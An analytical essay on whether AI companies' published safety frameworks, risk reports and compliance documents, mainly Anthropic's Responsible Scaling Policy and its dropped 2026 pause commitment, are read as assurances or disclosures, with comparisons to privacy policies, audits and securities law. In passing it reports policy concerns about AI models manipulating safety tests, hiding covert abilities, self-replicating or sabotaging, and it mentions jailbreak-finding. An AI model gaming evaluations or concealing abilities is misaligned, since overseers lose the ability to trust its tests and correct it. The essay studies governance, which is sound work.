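# Published AI risk policies: are they read as assurances or as disclosures?

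## What do AI companies publish about risk, and what separates an assurance from a disclosure?

The companies that build the most capable AI models publish documents about the severe dangers of those models, such as help with making a biological weapon, large cyberattacks, or an AI system escaping its operators' control. The companies explain how they test for these dangers, what the tests found, and what protections they have put in place. They began doing this voluntarily in 2023, and California and the European Union have since made part of it a legal requirement.

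Readers can take a published AI risk policy as a disclosure, in which the company describes the risk and leaves them to judge it, or as an assurance that they can rely on the company to keep the risk low. Many policies support both readings. The difference matters if a reader later comes to harm, because someone who relied on an assurance has a complaint against the company, while someone who read a disclosure knew the risk beforehand.

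### The documents

A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it assesses and manages severe risks from its models. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed the idea in 2023. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first one, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), that September. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), sixteen companies agreed to write such a policy at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve had published one, including Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, calls its policy the Preparedness Framework. According to *OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk*, an entry in AGORA, an archive of AI governance documents, the company was still developing the framework in October 2023, when it reported on voluntary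 commitments from that July.

Most frameworks require that if a model has capability X, then protections Y must be in place. Holden Karnofsky formalized this structure as "if-then commitments", according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The "if" half is a capability threshold, a level of model ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the ability to give significant help with a chemical or biological weapon to people who have only basic technical training. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks, conditions for holding back a release in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight.

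A system card has a narrower scope and is released with a particular model. Anthropic's cards describe a model's abilities, its known limitations, and the results of safety evaluations and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave). The obvious readers are customers deciding whether to use the model and researchers comparing it with the previous one.

Risk reports are newer. Anthropic introduced them in February 2026 and has committed to publishing one every three to six months. Each covers all the company's public models and some that it runs only internally, and gives an overall judgment of how large the risk is and whether the benefits justify it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues from claims graded by likelihood. Two of these are that unknown severe and pervasive misalignment, meaning a model that widely pursues aims its developers did not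 intend, is "very unlikely", and that catastrophic harm from such misalignment is only "somewhat likely to be mitigated". The report then lists limitations, the first being that the models may have stronger covert abilities than Anthropic believes. In March 2026, Williams and Freund observed in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organization GovAI, that no other leading developer explained its decisions to proceed in such a structured way.

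Along with its risk reports, Anthropic began a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of dated goals for its safety work. Anthropic intends it to act as a "forcing function" on the company's own departments, which have to coordinate to meet the dates, and to show other developers, policymakers and customers where safety practice is heading.

Companies publish other documents to comply with the law. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on December 19, 2025, less than two weeks before California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect. Anthropic was the first major AI company to detail such a plan, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). OpenAI published its equivalent, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on May 28, 2026. It serves as both OpenAI's framework under the California law and its public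 summary under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI.

Anthropic and OpenAI have kept their voluntary policies alongside newer documents that address legal requirements. Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) as its view of best practice, including where that view differs from what regulators require. OpenAI (2026) calls its Preparedness Framework the "foundation" and says the newer document applies relevant parts of it to specific legal obligations.

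As a result, OpenAI and Anthropic each have two policies whose key terms do not match. In its governance framework, OpenAI counts a risk as systemic if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, "severe harm" starts much higher, at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. Anthropic says its compliance framework covers cyberattacks, nuclear and radiological threats, and harmful manipulation, while the RSP's thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and the automation of research. In a footnote to the RSP, Anthropic says that it uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense and deals with statutory definitions elsewhere. A sentence such as "we keep catastrophic risk low" would therefore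 cover different events in each document, and a reader could carry it from one to the other without noticing that its meaning had changed.

### Disclosure, commitment, assurance

A disclosure gives readers information about a risk and leaves the judgment to them. A commitment is a statement that the company will do something, and the company can later keep, break or revise that commitment. An assurance invites readers to rely on a risk being controlled.

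Suppose a landlord is showing someone a flat. "The boiler failed twice last winter" is a disclosure. "I'll have it serviced before October" is a commitment. "You won't be cold here" is an assurance. A tenant in a hurry might conclude from any of these that the heating is taken care of. Three tests distinguish them.

| Statement | What would make it false? | What does it invite the tenant to do? | The flat is cold in January. Who let the tenant down? |
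|---|---|---|---|
| "The boiler failed twice last winter." | A different number of failures | Decide whether to rent, or buy a heater | Nobody, if the landlord had the facts right |
| "I'll have it serviced before October." | At the time, only the lack of any intention to do it; later he keeps it or breaks it | Expect the service, and complain if it doesn't happen | The landlord, but only if he skipped the service |
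| "You won't be cold here." | A cold flat | Stop worrying about the heating | The landlord, even if he serviced the boiler on time |

The last column matters most for AI companies. A landlord can keep every commitment he made, such as servicing the boiler, and still have given a false assurance, because he only partly controls whether the home is warm in January. Safety frameworks consist largely of commitments about what the company will do, while readers mostly care about whether anything terrible will happen.

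Philosophers of language have long distinguished reporting from promising. The course text *Speech Act* lists J. L. Austin's five classes of things people do in speaking, which include commissives, such as promising and betting, and verdictives, such as acquitting and diagnosing. Saarland University's *Searle's Classification of Speech Acts* summarizes John Searle's later revision, in which an assertive commits the speaker to something being the case and a commissive commits the speaker to doing something.

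Searle illustrates the difference in *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts* (1975) with an example from Elizabeth Anscombe. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him, writing down what he takes. The two lists could be identical. But if both lists have "bacon" on them and the man comes home with pork chops, the detective can correct his list by changing the word. The shopper has bought the wrong thing, and editing his list won't fix that. Searle calls this a difference in direction of fit, meaning that the detective has to make his words match the world, while the shopper has to make the world match his words.

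Companies revise their safety frameworks often, so it helps to ask whether a revision changes the commitment or the record of whether the company met it. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the RSP and reported that it had finished its latest round of evaluations three days after the three-month limit. The new version of the policy extended the limit to six months. Anthropic said the short interval led to rushed, lower-quality tests, which may well be a good reason to change the commitment. Anthropic still missed the original limit, and it recorded that it had.

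A sentence's grammar does not reliably show whether it is an assurance or a disclosure. In a passage of the Preparedness Framework that METR reproduces, OpenAI writes, "We do not deploy models that reach a High capability threshold" until safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk. The present tense makes this read like a description of current practice, but it works as a promise because it is part of a policy for models that do not exist yet.

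Direction of fit separates commitments from other statements, but it doesn't separate disclosures from assurances, because "the tests found these failures" and "the risk is low" both describe the world. A more useful distinction here is the one Moran (2005) draws in *Getting told and being believed* between believing a speaker and believing a statement. On his account, someone who tells you a thing gives you a reason to believe it that differs in kind from ordinary evidence, and you depend on the speaker's "free assurance" that it is so. Nickel, discussing the same view, uses the case of a man called Frost who reports that Shakespeare's diaries are not in the library. A person who believes Frost takes his word for it instead of weighing his claim with the other evidence.

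On this view, every sincere statement, including a disclosure, carries some assurance. When Anthropic reports a test result, it vouches that the test went that way. A company that makes a disclosure vouches for the facts and leaves the reader to draw the conclusion, while one that gives an assurance also vouches for the conclusion.

That means a disclosure must give readers enough of the facts to reach their own conclusions. Anthropic's RSP has a similar condition. It calls a risk report "significantly redacted" if the cuts leave a reader of the public version unable to "meaningfully assess whether they agree with our conclusions", and for Anthropic's most capable models that triggers an outside review. Such a report may still look like a disclosure because it contains threat models and pages of evaluations, but public readers have to take the company's word on the points that matter most.

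Auditors use "assurance" more narrowly, to mean an independent party's conclusion about someone else's statement, so a company cannot give this kind of assurance about itself. OpenAI's governance framework comes close to this meaning in a row headed "Security assurance", which lists outside audits and certifications of the company's security controls along with internal assessments. Those audits cover information security and don't assess whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

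### A close reading of Anthropic's policy

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on July 8, 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on December 2. Its central table lists capability thresholds, the protections Anthropic plans for its own models, and what it thinks any leading developer ought to do. Anthropic began separating its own plans from its industry-wide recommendations in a February 2026 rewrite. In its earlier *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), it had described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, though readers dispute how binding that commitment was. Anthropic justifies the change by arguing that a pause by one company could leave the world less safe if its rivals continued.

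The first row concerns AI that could help people with basic training make known types of chemical or biological weapons. In the middle column, Anthropic writes, "We will maintain or improve on our ASL-3 protections". ASL-3 is its name for a set of safeguards, including filters on what users ask and what the model answers, access controls, and security against theft. The sentence contains a factual claim, because it presupposes that these safeguards exist now, and a promise to keep them at least as strong. Anthropic would break the promise by weakening the safeguards, but not if they stayed just as strong and an attacker got through anyway. A hurried reader may mistake this promise to maintain protections for a promise that people will stay protected.

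Anthropic writes, "We expect to continuously meet the criteria in the right column", but adds that it "cannot make guarantees" because attackers keep adapting. The criteria amount to a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model. Anthropic is therefore forecasting safety without guaranteeing it. It makes the same distinction more sharply in its roadmap, where it says it "can and will maintain the rigor" of its protections but "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers".

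The word "guarantee" occurs four times in version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, and each time Anthropic is declining to give one. In the row on misaligned AI, its reason is that models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate the tests. This discloses a possible weakness in the company's own evidence, and a reader who skips it as legal boilerplate misses one of the more important admissions in the policy.

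The recommendations in the right column are what Searle calls directives, attempts to get someone to act, rather than reports, forecasts or promises. One says that "a frontier developer should make a strong argument" that its models won't enable catastrophe, which applies to the whole industry, including Anthropic. Readers can mistake these recommendations for Anthropic's own commitments. In the row on novel chemical and biological weapons, which covers weapons worse than any yet made, the right column calls for security roughly at RAND SL4, a standard that Williams and Freund describe as protection against theft by state-level attackers. In the middle column, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3 over a wider range of uses, and some work with policymakers. It does not forecast that it will meet the criteria on the right, as it does in the first row. Someone who searches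 Anthropic's safety policy for "SL4" may still conclude that Anthropic has undertaken to reach it, although Anthropic says plainly that it "cannot unilaterally and unconditionally commit" to the recommendations in the right column.

In an appendix, however, Anthropic promises to require such a strong argument of itself, and to delay development as needed, if it has built a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. Under that condition, Anthropic commits itself to what it otherwise recommends for everyone, though it also decides whether the condition holds.

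Roadmap goals are the hardest to classify. In the RSP's introduction, Anthropic calls them "not hard commitments but rather public goals", which makes each one a statement of intention with a date. Several reappear in the middle column of the table, in the row on automated research, under the words "We will". Anthropic calls that column's contents a plan in the heading and "commitments drawn from other sections of this policy and associated artifacts" in a footnote to the heading. In the introduction, it speaks of plans "which we expect to achieve". The project to log and analyze all critical AI development inside the company is therefore a goal, a plan, a commitment or a forecast, depending on the passage. If Anthropic misses the date, the text supports reading this as either an unmet ambition or a broken commitment.

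Careful readers have interpreted this row differently. Williams and Freund, writing about version 3.0, list it among the unilateral commitments and take Anthropic to be committing to *pursue* the goals, which seems the most natural way to reconcile the passages. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, said "We need new words for things" in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complaining that neither the goals nor the commitments were actually commitments.

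Anthropic has so far handled the goals as one would handle intentions. One began "We will establish an internal jailbreak-finding method", a jailbreak being a trick that gets a model past its safeguards. In the next paragraph, preserved in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company said it had "moderate confidence" of success, which is too little for a promise. Anthropic met the goal about three months early, with an automated system that matched or beat the best human entry in all 24 comparisons. On May 5, 2026, ten days before the first phase of two ambitious security projects was due, Anthropic moved the date to September 30, explaining that it had shifted resources to broader security work. In October it judged that it had "broadly achieved the substantive components" of one of them, while noting that it had not focused on the matching physical security controls. Such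 changes are ordinary for an intention, and Anthropic recorded them rather candidly, but if the goal had been a promise, the company would have been releasing itself from it in May.

The policy does contain plain promises, mostly about procedure. The governance section opens with the words "We commit", and Anthropic's commitments there include showing complete risk reports to at least 200 employees and paying for a yearly outside check on whether it followed its main procedures. These are things a company can simply do. Anthropic also promises that when it describes a safeguard in a risk report, it will either keep its practice in line with the description or report noteworthy changes, generally in a later report. It could therefore keep this promise even if a reader who relies on the description learns only some months later that it no longer holds.

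Companies come closest to giving an assurance in these documents when they judge the level of risk. In the roadmap, Anthropic says it believes its methods are sufficient to make the case that the risk of catastrophic sabotage by its models is "very low (though not negligible)". This resembles Austin's diagnosis more than his promise. Few readers can repeat the assessment themselves, and most people who hear "very low" from a doctor stop worrying, even if the doctor adds a qualification.

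Many readers will also read only a summary of the policy. On its Transparency Hub, which describes its safety practices for the general public, Anthropic writes that when models reach certain thresholds "we will implement additional safeguards". The page has no second column and no mention of what Anthropic cannot guarantee. It also describes risk reports as "subject to review by independent external parties", whereas in the RSP Anthropic says it *aims* for such review and requires it only in limited circumstances.

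## Do outsiders read these documents as guarantees?

Many close readers of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took it as a binding promise to stop building more powerful models if safety work fell behind. Anthropic withdrew that promise in February 2026. The argument that followed, mostly among researchers, bloggers and journalists, is the best available record of how outsiders understand a safety framework. No published survey or experiment appears to have tested what the general public, customers, officials or investors think such a document commits a company to. The nearest evidence on those groups comes from research on privacy policies and company audits.

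### The promise to pause

In the first version of the policy, effective September 19, 2023, Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. Each level required stricter protections than the one below. Anthropic placed Claude 2 at ASL-2, meaning it showed early signs of dangerous abilities but did not yet pose a risk of catastrophe. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and keep running without human help.

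Anthropic wrote in bold type that following this scheme "implies that we commit to pause the scaling" of its models, or delay their release, whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to comply with the safety procedures for their level. Anthropic would test a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute (roughly, the computing power needed to reach the same ability without better training methods) and every three months. It designed the tests to trigger before a model became truly dangerous. If a model triggered them and the next level's protections against theft and escape weren't ready, Anthropic would stop training and investigate. It could resume only if the test turned out to be overcautious or the protections were in place.

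Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause. It expected the ASL-3 requirements to be "difficult, binding constraints", perhaps within a year or two.

The company also drew attention to the pledge. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, said the company was adopting its protocols "unilaterally" and that the commitment to pause was perhaps their most notable aspect. Its public announcement, preserved on the page *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, compared the policy to the tests that car and aircraft makers carry out to "rigorously demonstrate the safety of a product" before selling it. That comparison goes further than a promise to pause, because most airline passengers take aircraft certification to mean that the plane is safe, rather than as a disclosure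 of risks for them to weigh.

Anthropic reserved the right to change the policy. Its board could approve an update after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect some of the company's directors. Anthropic expected most updates to be "incremental", such as adding a new level or adjusting the tests. It could imagine a "substantial loosening" in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that it was about to cause a global catastrophe. Ordinary commercial competition is much less extreme than that. In a footnote about how to measure risk, Anthropic also wrote that other companies' dangerous language models would not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous.

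Anthropic widened the exception in October 2024. Under version 2, as Williams and Freund explain, it might lower its safeguards if any other developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. This exception was in a footnote. Anthropic described the update in its changelog as "maintaining our commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards, and in March 2025 it opened the policy's executive summary with the same commitment. Someone who read only the summary would have seen the commitment but not the exception.

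Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, effective February 24, 2026, dropped the language that implied a unilateral pause. Anthropic was worried about having to pause while its rivals carried on, though it said this had not yet happened. It therefore withdrew the promise before competition had forced it to choose whether to keep it.

The rewrite left existing safeguards in place but changed Anthropic's plans for future ones. Williams and Freund say that Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards, which it could relax if competitors didn't adopt similar ones, and now starts from weaker safeguards, which it strengthens if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. For example, Anthropic no longer commits to security against state-level theft on its own, and instead recommends it for the whole industry. The company also stopped specifying safeguards two levels ahead of its current models,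 a practice it now considered "overly rigid".

### Who thought it was binding?

Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who helped draft the original Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), had defended it against a critic who complained that Anthropic did not make clear when it would pause or for how long. "It seems clear that you just haven't read Anthropic's RSP," Hubinger replied. He quoted the sentence in bold, said the conditions were "very clear", and called the criticism "exceedingly lazy". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces the exchange.

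After the 2026 rewrite, Hubinger said he had meant only that Anthropic had stated clearly where the lines were, not that they would never move. That fairly describes his literal words, because the conditions were in the text. But the critic had asked when Anthropic would *actually* stop, and a true answer would have had to include the fact that Anthropic could change the conditions first. Most people following the exchange would probably have concluded that the commitment was firm and that the critic had been careless.

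Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, reports that the same thing happened in private. He says Anthropic employees told him "on more than a dozen occasions" that the policy bound them to a mast, as Ulysses was bound so that he couldn't steer toward the Sirens. Some told him they were aiming to withstand state-backed hackers and were ready to pause if they couldn't. Habryka is a critic of the company recalling private conversations, but his account fits Hubinger's public remarks, and he exempts Holden Karnofsky, who he says had always described the policy to him as a weaker kind of commitment.

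Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic had broken promises "that people relied upon". He accepted that the company had technically reserved the right to revise them, and gave it credit for announcing the change openly before it had to act on it. He and Habryka both objected that Anthropic had benefited from its promise to pause before abandoning it. Habryka thought the promise had given senior employees social license to work at a company building dangerous technology and had reduced the pressure on them from critics. Neither thought Anthropic should pause merely because it had once said it would, and Habryka called the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thought abandoning it was right.

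Mowshowitz also saw the change as part of a pattern. Before the policy existed, many people in AI safety understood that Anthropic would not push the frontier of AI capabilities, but the company later did. He quotes Ruben Bloom, who says employees gave him that assurance in 2022 as a reason to worry less, and that the scaling policy later replaced it as the reason to trust Anthropic. Someone who had heard both assurances would understandably be more upset by a second change of position than someone who had read only the policy.

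Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of these policies in 2023 and later led Anthropic's rewrite, replies that the policy was always open to revision. He says it always included a warning that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones, and that he expected a first attempt at a new kind of risk policy to change a lot. He wants people to judge each revision on its merits, without presuming that loosening a commitment is dishonorable. He also believes the old commitments put unhealthy pressure on the company's risk assessments. But he concedes that people could easily think Anthropic had bound itself to pause unilaterally, and he holds Anthropic responsible for that impression.

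Hubinger's defense is stronger for 2024 than for 2023. From version 2 onward, anyone who read the footnotes could see that Anthropic might lower its safeguards because a competitor had. The only comparable language in version 1 was the emergency clause about a rogue state and imminent catastrophe, which Williams and Freund call a "narrow reference". Hubinger was quoting version 1 when he told the critic to read the policy more carefully. A careful reader of that version would have learned that Anthropic could change its procedures but expected to change them only a little.

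The concession is stronger evidence than the defense, since Karnofsky had every reason to blame careless readers. Williams and Freund, who largely accept Anthropic's reasons for the rewrite, reach the same conclusion. They write that Anthropic "gave the impression that its pause commitment was binding", that many people seem to have interpreted it that way, and that the company failed to correct them.

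Whether this is a broken promise depends partly on how much a right to revise can excuse. Suppose a friend offers to drive you to the airport next month but says her plans may change. If she cancels with two weeks' notice and a good reason, she has only done what she said she might. But if her housemates have spent the month telling you it would be silly to book a taxi, you have a legitimate complaint, even though her original words haven't changed. Both sides of the Anthropic dispute can be right about the policy's text, but the critics' best evidence is what employees said about it.

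It is harder to establish how much people relied on the promise. Critics say some people made career decisions because of it. Karnofsky thinks there is probably some truth in this but says he has seen few specifics about who promised what to whom, and nobody seems to have collected them systematically. Robert Long, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, thinks the disagreement with Hubinger is largely about what "commitment" means, although he agrees with Habryka about the word's connotations.

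### Readers who were not persuaded

Many attentive readers never believed the promise. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime advocate of halting AI development, said he would probably feel betrayed if he'd ever had "the faintest, tiniest credence" in the policy. Williams and Freund say they had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made the point before the rewrite, in a review that appears below the announcement in *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*. He thought Anthropic's presentation of the policy was misleading in practice, at least to people in AI safety. He wrote that Anthropic's statement that the system "implicitly requires" a temporary pause might be technically true, but that people had read it and similar statements as a claim that Anthropic would wait until its safeguards were good enough, which he did not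 expect it to do. He had the impression that many Anthropic employees hadn't thought the matter through and also believed the company would be more cautious than was plausible.

That last observation complicates the idea that insiders knowingly mislead outsiders, because employees can misread the policy too. Karnofsky describes a similar confusion inside the company over the ASL-3 security standard. Some people there thought it meant that even sophisticated technical staff with authorized access shouldn't be able to steal a model, while others thought it required much less. If colleagues who can ask each other what a sentence means still disagree about it, outsiders are unlikely to understand it better from the published text alone.

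Comments on the 2023 announcement show that outsiders disagreed from the start. One began "Yay Anthropic" and praised the commitment to pause training if a model failed the tests. Another commenter advised removing the "Yay", because the policy let Anthropic continue past dangerous levels with less than military-grade security. Someone also complained that the security commitments were "merely aspirational" and had no timeline. A reply argued that the timeline was fairly strong, since Anthropic had to meet the commitments before building an ASL-3 model. The response to this pointed out that Anthropic had written "labs should" rather than "we will" in the appendix.

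These early comments are in one respect better evidence than the arguments of 2026, because the commenters could not know that Anthropic would drop the promise and so weren't influenced by hindsight. Close readers seem to have disagreed, with some finding a firm commitment and others noticing the gap between "should" and "will".

Even the readers who trusted the policy most seem to have trusted it as a commitment rather than an assurance of safety. They believed Anthropic would stop under certain conditions, but many of them thought AI development extremely dangerous. Mowshowitz describes the policy as a compromise in which Anthropic could carry on for now because it had agreed to stop later if necessary. People who held that view valued the promise to pause because they didn't trust companies' judgments that the risk was low.

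Anthropic's recent conduct has reopened the question of how far to trust its statements. In late November 2026, the company delayed pre-training its next model, the first main stage of building it, until at least January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that it did so to address safety and security concerns, although no incident had prompted the decision. Mowshowitz had written in the spring that if Anthropic paused for an extended period, to its own serious disadvantage, he would say publicly that he had been wrong about the company. This delay may be too short to meet his condition, but it shows that Anthropic will sometimes slow down without a binding rule that requires it.

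When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay, he rejected a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". But Amodei (2026) also wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that he believes AI can be built safely, adding in parentheses, "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". He gave no test, threshold or procedure for deciding when that point had come. Readers who took the 2023 policy as binding could easily read this sentence as binding too, although Anthropic has given them much less to check it against.

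### From the policy to the headlines

News coverage described the policy in simpler and often firmer terms. The Wall Street Journal's headline, which Mowshowitz quotes, was "Anthropic Dials Back AI Safety Commitments". PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* used the word "promise". In *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers*, from the AI Now Institute, Sarah Myers West, co-director of the research organization, said the old policy meant that if Anthropic believed its tools had outstripped its ability to control them, "they would stop building them".

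These are reasonable summaries of the sentence in bold. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* went further, describing a "binary trigger" under which the company would stop training at a particular threshold "unless it could be certain that AI would be safe". In the 2025 version, Anthropic committed to keeping risks "below acceptable levels", a standard that allows some risk and lets Anthropic decide how much is acceptable. Anthropic had never promised certainty, so Semafor's summary turned a commitment to take precautions into something close to a guarantee of safety.

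That is a small but direct example of how readers can come away with an assurance that the company never wrote. The footnotes drop out first, then the qualifications, and someone who sees only the news story can't tell they were ever there.

The headlines don't show what the public had believed beforehand. Many people probably first heard of the promise when they read that Anthropic had dropped it. The people who argued about it online are a poor sample of the public because they chose to take part, and those who felt betrayed or vindicated had the most reason to write. Many of them also knew Anthropic employees personally. Customers choosing a model for their business, or legislators drafting a bill, were reading for other purposes. Anthropic's statement to the British government shows what the company wanted officials to notice, but not what they understood.

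### What people think a privacy policy promises

Privacy policies are the closest everyday comparison. A privacy policy discloses what a website does with visitors' personal information, which may include selling it to any buyer. Yet many Americans have taken the existence of a policy as a sign that their information is protected.

Joseph Turow, a communication scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, tested this for website privacy policies in *Americans and Online Privacy* (2003), a telephone survey of 1,200 adults who used the internet at home. He found that 57% wrongly believed that a website with a privacy policy would not share their information with other websites or companies. For *The Tradeoff Fallacy* (2015), Turow, Hennessy and Draper asked 1,506 adult internet users a similar question, but specified that the site would not share information without permission. Of these, 65%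 did not know the statement was false, including people who said they weren't sure. Because the wording differs and the second figure includes unsure respondents, the surveys don't show that the error became more common, but they do show that it was widespread more than a decade apart.

The comparison with privacy policies holds best for people who know that a safety framework exists but haven't read it. "Responsible Scaling Policy" sounds at least as reassuring as "privacy policy", and the documents are too long and technical for most people to read. If more than half of internet users believe that a website doesn't share their data because of the title "privacy policy", some people could plausibly believe that an AI company has its risks under control because of the title of its framework.

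But almost everyone who uses the internet has encountered privacy policies. Relatively few people have encountered a safety framework, and a document can't reassure people who have never heard of it. AI companies also warn loudly about the dangers of their technology, while most websites don't warn about data sharing, so people may already be worried when they read a safety framework. The survey question also had a correct answer. A person who infers from Anthropic's policy that the company has some safeguards is right, but may overestimate how well they work, which a true-or-false question can't easily measure. The surveys therefore make it plausible that people misread safety documents from their titles, but they give no estimate of how many do.

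### What people think an audit promises

An audit is closer to a risk report in its subject matter. An auditor examines a company's accounts and gives an opinion on whether they are free of significant errors. The opinion offers "reasonable" assurance, which falls short of a guarantee, and it doesn't certify that the company is well run or will survive the year. People who rely on audits often expect more, including that the auditor has caught any fraud. Accounting researchers call this difference the expectation gap.

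In *An Empirical Study of the Audit Expectation-Performance Gap* (1993), Brenda Porter measured the gap between what people expect of auditors and what auditors do, using a survey of auditors, company officials and users of audited accounts in New Zealand. She attributed 34% of the gap to unreasonable expectations, 16% to auditors performing their existing duties badly, and 50% to duties that the public could reasonably expect of auditors but that the law and professional standards didn't impose.

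Porter's division is useful for the Anthropic case because it leaves open whether disappointed readers misunderstood the policy. Karnofsky treats the expectation of an unconditional pause as unreasonable, and thinks a policy of this kind should change as the company learns. Mowshowitz and Habryka think it was reasonable to expect Anthropic to say so if its promise was conditional. In Porter's terms, the two sides disagree about whether the gap lies in the public's expectations or in the standard Anthropic set for itself. Researchers who surveyed only how many people "overestimated" the policy would be assuming, without examining the dispute, that the company was right.

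Readers can mistake a safety framework for a promise about outcomes, as users of audits do. An auditor promises to follow a procedure with proper care, but users hope an audit means the company won't collapse.

The comparison with audits is weaker on authorship. An auditor is independent of the company's management and works to professional standards that apply to every audit, so users have some basis for relying on the opinion. A company writes its own safety framework or system card, and readers may discount its claims for that reason, as Yudkowsky and Greenblatt did. Audit users have also had generations to form expectations, whereas risk reports are much newer and most people have no settled idea of what one is supposed to promise.

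## How does securities law make companies disclose risk, and does it inform investors?

Companies that sell shares to the public in the United States must publish warnings, called risk factors, about what could go wrong with their business. Investors have had decades to get used to these warnings, while AI safety frameworks are only about three years old. A company is also harder to sue over a problem it warned about in advance, so a risk factor can be useful to the company even if investors learn nothing from it.

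### What a company has to disclose

The central rule is Item 105 of Regulation S-K, a set of disclosure requirements from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. Under the text reproduced in Bond Dealers of America's *Risk Factor Disclosure in Municipal Offerings*, a company must discuss the material factors that make an investment in it "speculative or risky", describe each one in a subheading, and explain concisely how it affects the company or its securities. The company must also use plain English, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *(Item 105) Risk factors*.

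"Material" means important to a reasonable investor, so the rule is narrower than it may sound to someone worried about AI. If a criminal used a model to kill many people, the developer's risk factor would be about the resulting lawsuits and lost customers. The company wouldn't need a risk factor for a harm that fell entirely on strangers and never cost it anything.

The SEC issued guidance on disclosing risk for sellers of "speculative" securities in 1964, made risk factors a formal requirement for all offerings in 1982, and extended the requirement to annual and quarterly reports in 2005, according to Corporate Compliance Insights. The lists grew, and by 2020 the SEC was concerned about their length and "generic nature", according to JD Supra, and it rewrote the rule. Item 105 now says that presenting risks that could apply to any company "is discouraged". A company that still includes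 such risks must put them at the end, under the heading "General Risk Factors", and any company whose risk discussion exceeds 15 pages must add a summary.

The new rule seems to have done little to discourage long, generic risk disclosures. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Largest Companies View AI as a Risk Multiplier* (2024) tracked large companies over the rule's first four years. About 22% included a summary in the first year and 24% in the fourth, so the longest discussions apparently didn't get shorter. The average company had five headings with six risk factors under each, and the headings were often very generic. In the latest year, 28% of companies listed more risks than the year before.

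### How a warning protects the company

Companies often make forecasts that turn out wrong, and investors who lose money may sue over them. In 1995 Congress created a safe harbor for forward-looking statements, which include financial projections, management's plans for future operations, and the assumptions behind either. Under the U.S. Code's *Application of safe harbor for forward-looking statements*, a company can defeat a private lawsuit over such a statement by showing that the statement was immaterial, or that the company labeled it as forward-looking and included "meaningful cautionary statements" about important factors that could change the outcome. The company also wins if the investor fails to prove that an executive officer who made or approved the statement actually knew it was false or misleading.

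Suppose a chipmaker forecasts that sales will grow by 20% and warns that its only factory stands on a flood plain. The factory then floods and sales fall. The warning gives the chipmaker a defense against investors who sue over the forecast, and it also gave those investors useful information. If the company had warned only that natural disasters could disrupt production, investors would have learned much less, and a court ought to find the warning less "meaningful".

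Because these defenses are joined by "or", Horwich argues in *Cleaning the Murky Safe Harbor for Forward-Looking Statements* that a meaningful caution is a complete defense even if the company knew its projection was false. On this reading, the chipmaker could publish a forecast that its executives did not believe, so long as it properly warned investors about what might go wrong. The SEC has urged courts to consider what a company knew about past events when they judge whether its caution was good enough.

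The safe harbor applies only to private lawsuits under the securities statutes, so it doesn't stop the SEC from acting. It covers only companies that already file regular reports with the SEC and some people who speak for them, including an outside reviewer the company has hired. Congress also excluded statements made in connection with an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public. Anthropic has filed a prospectus for its own IPO, so it can't rely on the safe harbor for its forecasts there.

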